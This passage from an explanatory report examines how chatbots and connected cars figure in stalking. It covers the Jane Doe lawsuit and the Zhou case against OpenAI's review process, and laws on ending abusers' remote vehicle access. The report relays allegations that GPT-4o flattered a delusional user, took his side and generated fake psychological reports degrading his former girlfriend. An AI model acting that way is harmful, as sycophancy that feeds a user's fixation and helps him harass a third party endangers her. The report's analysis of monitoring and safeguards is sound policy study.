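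Instructions for removing someone's access are harder to make safe. A survivor needs them to get an abuser out of her account, but an abuser could use them to lock her out of her own home, as one did by changing the code on a shared door lock. The manufacturer, unlike a chatbot, can see who is on the account and who has been using the device. A chatbot could explain that removal is possible and refer the user to the manufacturer, but that helps a survivor only if the manufacturer will act for someone whose name is not on the car's title.

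## Two stalking cases and how the AI company responded

Even if a chatbot cannot tell a survivor from an abuser by a single question, months of conversation may give much clearer signs. The company that runs it can then suspend the account or call the police, as well as refuse to help. OpenAI's staff faced such decisions in two American cases involving ChatGPT, one in California and one in Florida, with very different results. Nothing published links either case to a car or household device, but in both the user made clear which woman he was fixated on, and monitoring should work best when the target is that clear.

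### What Jane Doe alleges

On 9 April 2026, a San Francisco woman sued OpenAI under the name Jane Doe. In *Complaint*, Doe (2026) describes her former boyfriend as a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur who became convinced, after months of heavy ChatGPT use, that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. No trial is known to have tested her allegations. According to the complaint, GPT-4o rated him a "level 10 in sanity" and took his side about the breakup. He used it to produce dozens of reports on Doe that imitated psychological assessments, one of which gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. He sent such reports to her family, friends, colleagues and clients.

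On 28 August 2025, after an automated flag, OpenAI told the man that it had deactivated his account for activity it classed as "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and the company replied the same day that it had carefully reviewed the account and would not consider further appeals. A day later it wrote that the deactivation had been incorrect, apologised for any inconvenience and restored his access. Doe attributes the reversal to a human member of the safety team.

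She knows about these emails because he blind-copied her on his correspondence with OpenAI. She had no access to his chats when she filed the complaint, which weakens some of her other claims. For instance, the complaint alleges that the account contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation" when the employee reviewed it, but its evidence for those titles is a screenshot from about 25 September, nearly four weeks after the review. The second title may also be less sinister than it sounds. *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, suggests that it refers to the man's theory that mothers' sleep apnea suffocates unborn babies. The complaint lists a paper on that subject among his files.

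It is not publicly known what set off the weapons flag. If it was a false alarm, the reviewer could have correctly found no bomb-making and restored the account without noticing signs of stalking, such as the user scoring his former girlfriend's honesty. The complaint cites the man's later arrest over bomb threats as confirmation that the flag was correct, but charges from January are weak evidence of what he was typing in August.

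OpenAI then received clearer warnings. Within days of regaining access, the man emailed its Trust and Safety team a link to one of the reports, which gave Doe's full name. The team replied with advice about logging in. On 13 November Doe wrote to the company. She named him, called him her "ex-boyfriend and stalker", described the reports and asked for a permanent ban. The next day OpenAI's support desk replied that what she described was "extremely serious and troubling" and that it was reviewing the information. She says she heard nothing more.

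The man's threats became more explicit. In a voicemail at the end of December, he warned Doe that she might not walk away with her legs intact. He also used ChatGPT to encode a message suggesting that she was dead and sent it to her and her relatives. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts, including communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent and committed him to a mental health facility. According to *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (Doe, 2026), the state took too long to transfer him there from jail, so the court dismissed the charges and released him on 8 April.

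In her November email, Doe wrote that the humiliation would have been "impossible otherwise". That is probably an overstatement, since a determined man can write cruel letters without help. But dozens of long reports in a clinical style would have taken him far longer to write without the model, which is volume uplift, and their professional look may have increased the harm per attempt. Her claim that the model fed his fixation concerns a different effect, because comparing success rates doesn't measure whether a model persuades someone to try in the first place.

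### OpenAI's reply and the court order

Doe's lawyers contacted OpenAI on the day of the man's release. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it suspended the account that day, when it was first informed of the situation. That claim is hard to reconcile with the November reply, which Doe's lawyers cite as an exhibit to *Declaration of Jane Doe* (Doe, 2026). The lawyers also say OpenAI agreed to the suspension only on 9 April, after they had given notice that they were going to court.

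Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) quotes the company's public statement. OpenAI said it was reviewing the filing, had suspended the relevant accounts, and had continued to train ChatGPT to recognise distress and calm conversations down. It did not explain in the statement why it restored the account in August or what became of Doe's November complaint.

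On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers copies of the chat logs by 17 April. Doe had also wanted the company to notify her if the man tried to come back and to warn anyone else his chats identified as a target. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions* reports that OpenAI agreed to the block and rejected the rest. The outcome of the May hearing does not appear to be public. By August, another judge in the city was handling a group of lawsuits over suicide and self-harm together, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), but it is unclear whether Doe's is one of them.

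At the April hearing, OpenAI's lawyers argued that barring a person from ChatGPT entirely could violate his right to free speech, relying on a Supreme Court decision against a broad ban on using internet platforms. The Volokh Conspiracy shares some of that concern, particularly because the man was not a party to the case and the court did not hear from him. But it adds that OpenAI could cut him off itself without raising a constitutional problem. A company can therefore suspend a user faster and with fewer legal obstacles than a court can. If Doe's account is accurate, OpenAI had that option for nearly five months after she wrote.

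### Darren Zhou's messages

In Florida, OpenAI itself reported a user to the authorities. In March 2026 Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Palm Beach County, began writing to ChatGPT about the end of a six-month relationship. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on USA Today's coverage, says he described his former girlfriend's hobbies, the places she often went and his jealousy of other men around her. Investigators say the messages soon turned into threats to rape and murder her and then kill himself.

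OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May federal agents passed two months of his messages to the county sheriff's office. In the messages, he named weapons he claimed to have bought and gave details about tracking the woman's schedule and location, according to *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026). The published accounts do not explain how he tracked her. His lawyer later said that he did not own any guns, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026).

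Officers checked on the safety of the woman, who was 21. She told them she had broken up with Zhou by phone because she feared his reaction. Since then she had received a stream of harassing messages, some of them anonymous, and had saved screenshots. Detectives compared the screenshots with Zhou's chats and found details in both that were unique to him. Without those matching details, detectives might not have been able to prove who sent the anonymous messages, and the chats might have been dismissed as fantasy, although a deputy who read them thought they showed rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting.

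Police arrested Zhou in May. On 13 August he pleaded guilty to three felonies: aggravated stalking, written threats to kill or injure, and unlawful use of a two-way communication device. Together they carried up to 25 years in prison. Under a plea agreement, the judge withheld adjudication, which spares him a felony conviction. The judge sentenced him to eight years' probation, two of them with a GPS ankle monitor. He must also attend a programme for people who abuse their partners, stay away from the victim and possess no weapons.

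The report to the FBI may have prevented a murder, though nobody can know whether Zhou would have acted. It may also have come late. According to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*, Zhou said in March that he would kill her by the end of the month. If that date is right, his deadline passed at least a month before the sheriff's office had the messages. It is not publicly known when OpenAI's software first flagged him or how long the FBI held the material, so the delay could have been at OpenAI or the FBI.

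The records the sheriff's office received contained only Zhou's side of the conversation, so outsiders cannot tell whether ChatGPT refused him, urged him to get help or answered his questions. The case therefore provides no evidence of uplift.

### From the flag to the police

The process has several steps, and a failure at any of them can leave a victim unprotected. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's software looks for signs that a user may be planning to hurt someone. A small team can then review the conversations, and in serious cases the company may alert the police. 박 cites OpenAI's website as setting the threshold at an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others.

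| Step | Doe's former boyfriend (alleged) | Zhou |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | 28 August 2025, for weapons | Date not public |
| Human review | Upheld the suspension, then reversed it a day later | Found a threat serious enough to report |
| Account | Restored in August 2025, blocked in April 2026 | Not reported |
| Report to police | None known | To the FBI, which told the sheriff in May 2026 |
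| Contact with the victim | She complained in November 2025 and got one reply | Officers checked on her |

OpenAI needs less justification to suspend an account than to report its user to the police. According to the complaint, OpenAI's usage policies at the time forbade harassment, profiling, and scoring people by their behaviour. Doe's email described all three. Even if her former boyfriend had typed nothing that suggested imminent violence, OpenAI could have closed his account for breaking its rules.

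The "imminent" test also fits stalking poorly, because stalking tends to build up over months. Zhou was comparatively easy to classify because he set a date and named weapons. A man who spends seven months compiling reports on a former girlfriend may never type a single sentence that meets the test. Reviewers would have to judge the pattern, which they would not find by following a flag for weapons.

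Outsiders know little about how reviewers apply the threshold. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* lists what prosecutors have demanded from the company, including its internal policies and training materials since March 2024 on threats to others and on reporting possible crimes. A ban on harassment or tracking, such as Anthropic's, also doesn't establish when staff should call the police. Both cases concern OpenAI, so they don't show how Anthropic would have handled either man.

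Reports like the one about Zhou are still rare, according to 凤凰网. More often, the authorities approach the company. From July to December 2025, OpenAI received 309 requests for user data from government agencies and disclosed data for 209 of them. Ten were emergency requests, and it disclosed data for only one. The figures don't show whether the other nine were poorly justified or OpenAI was too cautious.

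### False alarms and private conversations

Many people say terrible things about a former partner without acting on them. An invented example shows why a company would want a person to read flagged conversations before anyone calls the police, and the drawback of doing so. In one week, ten million conversations mention a former partner, and 1,000 of them contain a genuine plan to hurt someone. The software catches 90% of the genuine plans and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations. Reviewers then forward 80% of the genuine plans they see and 2% of the false alarms.

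| Invented example | Genuine plans | Other conversations | Share that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| After the automated flag | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| After human review | 720 | 200 | 78% |

Roughly four in five of the reports that police receive are genuine, whereas without the reviewers they would receive about 11 false alarms for every real threat. But the reviewers also dismiss 180 real plans, more than the 100 that the software missed. Their mistakes are harder to correct than the software's, because a dismissed flag looks like a closed case. According to Doe, roughly this happened in August 2025, although the flag may have concerned something else.

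The work is also slow. At ten minutes each, the 10,899 flagged conversations would occupy about 45 people full time, and two months of messages like Zhou's would take much longer. A company under pressure to save money might hire outside firms, but some users already object to that. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action alleging that other companies' staff read millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent.

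Survivors have particular reason to worry about who reads their chats. A woman who pastes her former husband's threats into a chatbot to ask whether they are serious enters the same words a filter looks for. A careless reviewer could suspend her account and cut her off from help, or send the police to her door while he is in the house. To avoid such a false alarm, reviewers need to read enough of the conversation to see who made the threats, which intrudes further on her privacy.

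None of this would catch most abusers who use a car's app. Zhou and Doe's former boyfriend made little effort to hide what they were thinking, but a man can ask which settings his app controls without mentioning his wife. In the earlier example, five everyday questions raised the chance that a user was a stalker to about 3%, which is far too low to justify calling the police. Monitoring is more promising when an AI agent does the work, because its commands may show it trying to access someone else's account or device.

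### When the victim complains

Victims often know things the software cannot detect. Doe knew that the person in the reports was real, that the reports were false, and that her former boyfriend was sending them to her clients. OpenAI had the conversations, so together they had nearly all the information needed to judge the case, but the complaint describes only one email from Doe and one reply.

Complaints also seem a better use of reviewers' time than automated flags. If half of the complaints like Doe's were true (another invented figure), a reviewer would find about six times as many real cases per hour by reading complaints as by reading flagged conversations, 8% of which were genuine.

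Some complaints will be malicious. An abuser could report his victim as the stalker to have her account closed, which is the problem Judge Karnow saw for Tesla. An AI company can check a complaint more easily. Tesla would have had to judge a dispute between spouses, whereas OpenAI only had to check whether the account contained psychological reports about the woman who had complained.

Doe also wanted to know what the chats contained about her. OpenAI had reason to hesitate because the logs contained a mentally ill man's private conversations, and someone could invent a stalking complaint to read a former partner's chats. The judge released the logs to Doe's lawyers. A company could instead tell a victim whether it had suspended the user and whether it had contacted the police, which would help her plan for her safety without revealing the user's conversations.

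It is unsettled whether the law requires even that much. In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would be weaker against Doe, who had told OpenAI in writing whom the user was targeting.

### Checking who gets the strongest security tools

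A company can also decide beforehand who gets the most dangerous technical abilities. Anthropic did this in June 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). It added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations its Claude Mythos Preview model for defensive security work. A week later it released Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners only, and a related model, Claude Fable 5, for wider use with extra safeguards.

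Such checks matter most for attacks that depend on a security flaw. A novice who wants to break into a carmaker's remote service is unlikely to pass as one of its security partners. Someone who already has a login to his former partner's car needs no special model, so vetting won't stop him. Vetting confirms who a person is or whom they work for, but not what they intend. An employee of an approved organisation could still use the model to stalk a former partner, just as Subaru's staff could look up any customer's car. Verification would at least put the employee's name on record, which should deter some people and would help investigators afterwards.

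Vetting also has a drawback for the public. Sammy Azdoufal exposed the flaw in DJI's vacuums while working on a hobby project, and Sam Curry's group tested carmakers' websites without being asked. If only large organisations get the best models, people like them will have weaker tools for finding flaws that companies have missed. Admitting individuals after checking them would allow more of this work than admitting only companies, but it would mean more identity documents to examine and more chances to be fooled.

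### Models that run in private

Faegre Drinker adds that Anthropic later suspended access to its security models. A company can withdraw a model that people reach through an online service, but not an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded and runs at home. It also cannot read that person's conversations, close an account or report anything to the FBI. Identity checks do not help if anybody can copy the model. A business that hosts an open-weight model for its customers can still monitor them, so these limits apply to private use.

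How much this weakens protection depends on the task. Models that run on an ordinary home computer can easily write a cruel report in clinical language, so a permanent ban from ChatGPT would not have prevented Doe's former boyfriend from producing more of them. It might still have slowed him down. He complained to OpenAI within days of losing his paid subscription and called access to his account a matter of life or death, which suggests he may not have been about to set up his own model. Breaking into well-protected systems takes more capable models. The self-spreading worm described earlier ran on one graphics processor, but experts had built the software around its model.

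If Zhou had typed the same messages into a private model on his own computer, the FBI would not have heard about them, and the investigation could have begun only if the woman had reported him. Some users will move to private models as they learn that companies read flagged chats, and careful planners are the most likely to do so. Others, like Zhou, will probably keep confiding in whatever chatbot they already use.

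Commands to a car or household device pass through the manufacturer's remote service even when nobody can monitor the model. The manufacturer can therefore choose, or be legally required, to record those commands and remove a user's access in cases that no AI company will see.

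## Laws on abusers' access and on device security

A carmaker can end an abuser's remote access whether or not he uses AI, but Mercedes and Tesla let men keep their access because their names were on the car's title. Since July 2025, California has required carmakers to end a person's remote access at the request of anyone who can prove a right to the car. British, European and United Nations rules address security flaws rather than abusers' access.

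### Who can ask, and with what proof

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California law, SB 1394, in September 2024. *SB-1394 Access to connected vehicle service* (California Legislature, 2024) requires the person making a request to supply the vehicle identification number and proof of legal possession. The proof can be the title, or a divorce decree, temporary court order or domestic violence restraining order that awards them the car or its exclusive use. They don't have to say that anyone has abused them.

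The carmaker then has two business days to end the other person's access. It may not charge a fee or ask the account holder to approve the change. Its website must carry a prominent link titled "HOW TO DISCONNECT REMOTE VEHICLE ACCESS", and it must explain how the driver can open a new account. Once access ends, the carmaker may not give the removed person any new data about the car or the driver. This ban does not cover older data, so an abuser may still have records of where a former partner used to go.

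These rules would have solved Christine Dowdall's problem if she had lived in California, because the court order granting her sole use of the Mercedes would have been sufficient proof. The San Francisco case is less clear because the couple owned their Tesla jointly, and SB 1394 accepts "a legal title" without specifying whether a joint one is enough. Under the law, a court order awarding sole possession or exclusive use does override a joint title.

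SB 1394 requires documents about the car instead of evidence of abuse, which avoids Judge Karnow's worry about invented complaints. Carmakers had objected that they could not override an owner. Under the law, ending remote access does not affect who owns the car, and companies are protected from liability for complying.

Under this approach, a survivor whose name is not on the title has to go to court first. An abuser whose name is on it could also use the same process to remove her, because nobody asks him about abuse either. She could reverse that with a court order, but she would have no access until she got one.

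Two business days can also be a long time for a survivor in immediate danger who needs her car to escape, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) warned. If she sends her request on a Friday, the carmaker has until Tuesday, or until Wednesday if Monday is a holiday. The carmaker must also send an automatic email confirming each request, which could warn an abuser who reads her messages.

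### The switch inside the car

The law's faster remedy is a control in the car that lets a driver immediately stop other people from seeing the car's location. The control must be easy to find and must work without an app, an account or a password. The carmaker may ask for a mobile number linked to the account but may not send a code to it. An abuser's former partner would probably know that number, unless it belonged to a phone she didn't know about. Only a driver inside the car can turn location sharing back on, and the account holder must not receive an alert.

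Many cars were due to have this switch by 1 July 2026. Three weeks before the deadline, lawmakers replaced the contents of an unrelated bill, SB 719, with a delay. The state senate gave final approval 33 to 0 on 29 June, and the Office of the Governor of California (2026) announced the next day that the governor had signed the bill. The full text in GovBuddy's *SB 719* shows how the duties changed.

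| Duty | SB 1394 as passed in 2024 | After SB 719 |
|---|---|---|
| End a person's access on request | From 1 July 2025 | Still in force |
| Switch in older cars | 1 July 2026, if a software update can add it | 1 July 2027 for model year 2027 and earlier, unless "technologically infeasible" |
| Switch in newer cars | Cars made from 1 January 2028 | Model years 2028 to 2030: as soon as practicable after sale, unless infeasible; all cars from model year 2031 |
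| Notice to the driver | From 1 January 2028, when someone outside uses the remote functions or views the location | From model year 2031, whether location access is on |

The change to the notice has had less attention than the delay, but it removes information survivors need. Under the original version, a driver would have been alerted whenever somebody looked up her location or used the car's remote functions. The new notice shows only that people can see the location, which in many cars will be true all the time. It would have alerted Dowdall to the tracking service in her Mercedes, but not to her husband's use of it. It also doesn't cover remote commands, such as changes to the heating.

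In its press release *Automakers Warn Vehicle Sales in California at Risk Without Immediate Action*, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) called the delay an "additional year". The Consumer Federation of California, which had sponsored one of the bills behind SB 1394, told the Davis Vanguard (2026) that it was five years. The Alliance's figure is right for older cars whose makers can add the switch. For new cars, the firm deadline has moved from January 2028 to the 2031 model year, which will mostly go on sale in 2030, so the delay is between two and three years.

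### Is the switch too hard to build?

Carmakers say they could not add a new control in less than two years because they start developing a model seven to eight years before it goes on sale. They also have to adapt the control to many combinations of hardware and software. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 719 (Cabaldon)* (2026) quotes a letter in which the Alliance and a coalition of car dealers warned that a rushed update could impair safety features, navigation or driver assistance. The Alliance also said that the July deadline could force dealers to suspend sales of new and used cars.

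The safety concern deserves some weight, since a faulty update can affect every car that receives it. But leaving survivors without a switch is also unsafe. The mechanic who stopped the tracking in Dowdall's car also disabled its emergency call button. A switch designed and tested by the manufacturer would be safer than such a workaround.

The claim that the deadline was impossible is harder to accept when applied to the whole industry. SB 1394 excused older cars if a software update could not add the switch. General Motors and Ford already offered in-car settings for location sharing in 2024. Those settings may not have met every condition in the law, but they show that the basic function was feasible.

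The Consumer Federation's strongest objection is that carmakers can judge for themselves what is technologically infeasible. SB 719 does not define "technologically infeasible" or name anyone to check a carmaker's claim. The exception matters most for model years 2028 to 2030, because SB 1394 had allowed no exception for cars made from January 2028. A carmaker could sell those models without the switch and later decide that adding it was infeasible.

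A car thief could also press a switch that needs no password. The law reduces this problem by letting the carmaker keep locating the car, so the police could still ask the company for help. But the carmaker may also keep storing the driver's movements, as Subaru did, and its employees or an intruder could look them up.

### Which cars lost protection

SB 719 also narrowed the law to vehicles with a maximum loaded weight under 6,001 pounds. The committee's analysis describes this as an exemption for commercial vehicles, but the limit also excludes many large pickups and family SUVs, including the Tesla Model X, the car in the San Francisco lawsuit.

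SB 719 did not substantively change the proof or the deadline for requests, but its weight limit applies to the entire law. Owners of heavier vehicles therefore appear to have lost the right to make a request as well as the right to a switch, although the Alliance says that the bill makes "no substantive changes" to the request process. SB 719 also redefined a connected vehicle service as a mobile app instead of "any capability", so a carmaker could argue that access through a website no longer counts. Companies may still help these customers voluntarily, as they could before 2025.

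### How the request process has worked

Carmakers say their online request process is in operation, and the Assembly committee repeated this in June 2026. Nobody appears to have published how many people have used it, how many requests carmakers refused, or how often they met the two-day deadline, so the evidence that the process works comes from the companies required to offer it.

Weak penalties make this lack of figures more worrying. A breach of SB 1394 is an infraction, the lowest class of offence in California. According to the law firm Barack Ferrazzano's *New Domestic Violence Protections*, neither California's law nor a similar one in New York lets survivors sue a carmaker simply for breaking it. The firm adds that survivors might still rely on the duties these laws impose when bringing other claims. That could help someone in the position of the woman who sued Tesla, because a judge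 could now point to a process the company should have followed.

### Phone plans, New York and Congress

The model for these laws was the federal Safe Connections Act of 2022, which covers shared phone plans. FCC rules adopted in November 2023 require phone companies to separate a survivor's line from an abuser's account when the survivor asks. This prevents him from using the shared account to see whom she calls, but it does not remove him from her car's app, because the car has its own mobile connection.

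The FCC sent its letters to carmakers in January 2024, and in April it proposed to examine whether it could extend the protection to connected cars. The privacy groups EPIC and Public Knowledge urged it to act. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024) replied that the Safe Connections Act gave the FCC no power over how carmakers handle data, and asked for a law written for vehicles instead. The FCC is not known to have adopted a final rule.

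New York's law took effect in May 2025, before California's. According to IAPP's *New state laws protect abuse survivors from misuse of vehicle connectivity*, an applicant in New York must state in writing that she is a victim of domestic violence, but she has more ways to prove her right to the car than in California. For example, she can show that she was married to the abuser when he bought or leased it, so a wife whose name is not on the title can make a request without going to court first. An unmarried partner cannot use this option.

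In Congress, Debbie Dingell and Dan Crenshaw introduced the Safe Vehicle Access for Survivors Act in March 2025. A revised version is now part of a larger vehicle safety bill, which the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved by 48 votes to 1 in May 2026 (*E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House*, 2026).

| | California | New York | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the applicant report abuse? | No | Yes, in writing | Yes, and name the abuser |
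| Proof if the abuser is the sole owner | Court order | Court order, or marriage when he bought or leased the car | Court order |
| Time limit | Two business days | Two business days | Two business days |
| Control inside the car | Switch, delayed by SB 719 | Notice, with instructions for changing settings | None required |
| Penalty | Infraction | Up to $500 per violation | FCC enforcement |
| Status in early December 2026 | Requests in force, switch still to come | In force | Not yet law |

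The federal bill would protect survivors in all 50 states, including Louisiana, and address some dangers that California's law does not. Under the text from the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2026), a survivor could choose how the carmaker contacts her, so a confirmation need not go to an email account that the abuser reads. If the company intends to notify him, it would have to take reasonable steps to give her at least three days' warning and to wait until he has lost access. The FCC would also have to write rules and, in doing so, consider how to remove stored data and how to prevent abusers from making requests themselves.

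However, the federal bill could weaken protections for survivors in California and New York. It would bar states from setting their own request process or requiring a switch in the car. California would lose the immediate remedy that its lawmakers have already postponed, and a wife in New York would probably lose the ability to rely on her marriage. The Alliance supports the bill, which would replace differing state requirements with one national process and remove the requirement for the Alliance's members to build the switch.

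The committee's supporters plan to put the bill into a package that renews federal transport programmes. Congress moved the deadline for extending those programmes to 11 December (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*). On 2 December, *Division J Coalition Urges Congress to Restore Guaranteed Transportation Funding* (Wood, 2026) still described the package as "upcoming".

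None of these measures would help a survivor cut off an abuser's access to a thermostat, doorbell or door lock. *Car tracking can enable domestic abuse* (The Markup, 2024) reported that California lawmakers were also considering SB 1000, a bill to end abusers' access to internet-connected devices more generally.

### Rules on security flaws

Britain's product security regime has applied since April 2024 to consumer products that can connect to the internet or a home network, such as cameras, speakers and doorbells. Manufacturers must not give every unit the same default password or use one that is easy to guess. They must tell people how to report a flaw and say how long they will supply security updates. The law sets no minimum period, so a company can comply by announcing a short one.

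The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network, including any remote service that the manufacturer provides and the product needs to work. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is maliciously exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must also inform affected users. From December 2027, they will have to protect products against unauthorised access and to repair flaws, in most cases for at least five years.

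Both regimes leave out cars, which many countries, though not the United States, regulate under United Nations Regulation 155. Before a government approves a new model, the carmaker must show that it can manage the risk of cyberattacks throughout the vehicle's life. It has to assess the risks for each type of vehicle, watch for attacks, and report to the approving authority at least once a year. The threats it must consider include break-ins to its servers and employees who misuse their access.

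| Rules | Products | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK product security regime | Consumer connected products, but not cars | Safer passwords, a contact for reporting flaws, a stated update period | April 2024 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most connected hardware and software, but not cars | Report exploited flaws; later, secure design and repairs | September 2026 for reports, December 2027 for most other duties |
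| UN Regulation 155 | Cars, vans, trucks and buses | Manage cyber risk, monitor attacks, report yearly | In the EU, July 2022 for new models and July 2024 for all new vehicles |

The flaw in DJI's robot vacuums shows how much these rules differ. Britain's password rule would not have prevented it, because DJI's service failed to check which vacuum belonged to which customer. Britain also requires manufacturers to explain in English how to report a flaw, which might have helped Sammy Azdoufal, who found that DJI's reporting site was in Chinese. The European rules due in 2027 address the flaw, because they require protection against unauthorised access and cover the remote service as well as the vacuum.

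Whether Europe's new reporting duty would have applied to this flaw depends on who else had used it. A researcher's good-faith testing does not trigger the duty. The possible exceptions that DJI first mentioned might have triggered it, if the company had found reliable evidence of malicious use. But a company that does not look for misuse will have no such evidence to report, so a stalker who looked into one home could go unnoticed even under a 24-hour deadline.

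Regulation 155 does not apply in the United States, so it would not have protected the American drivers whom the Kia and Subaru flaws exposed. It also does not guarantee secure websites in countries that apply it, such as Japan, where the Subaru flaw also reached customers' accounts. A company can show in its yearly report that it has a sensible process and still make one mistake on an employee website that lets a stranger find a car.

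Penalties for breaking device-security laws can be much larger than those for failing to cut off an abuser's access. Britain can fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, for a security breach of the law. New York can fine a carmaker up to $500 for leaving a survivor's abuser connected.

### A valid login and a flaw

Security rules treat an intruder as someone without permission. A husband who set up the account has permission, so a car can meet every requirement of Regulation 155 and still show him where his wife is. Stronger login checks can leave a survivor worse off if the abuser is the administrator, because they make it harder for her to take control of the account.

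The laws on abusers' access, by contrast, do not address security flaws. SB 1394 does not require anyone to find or repair them, and removing a user's access would not have stopped someone from exploiting the flaw at Kia.

Once a carmaker has cut off an abuser's remote access to a car, the abuser may need a security flaw to regain it, and an AI model could help him find or use one. A survivor who uses SB 1394 to end that access therefore depends on the security of the carmaker's remote service, which the law does not improve.
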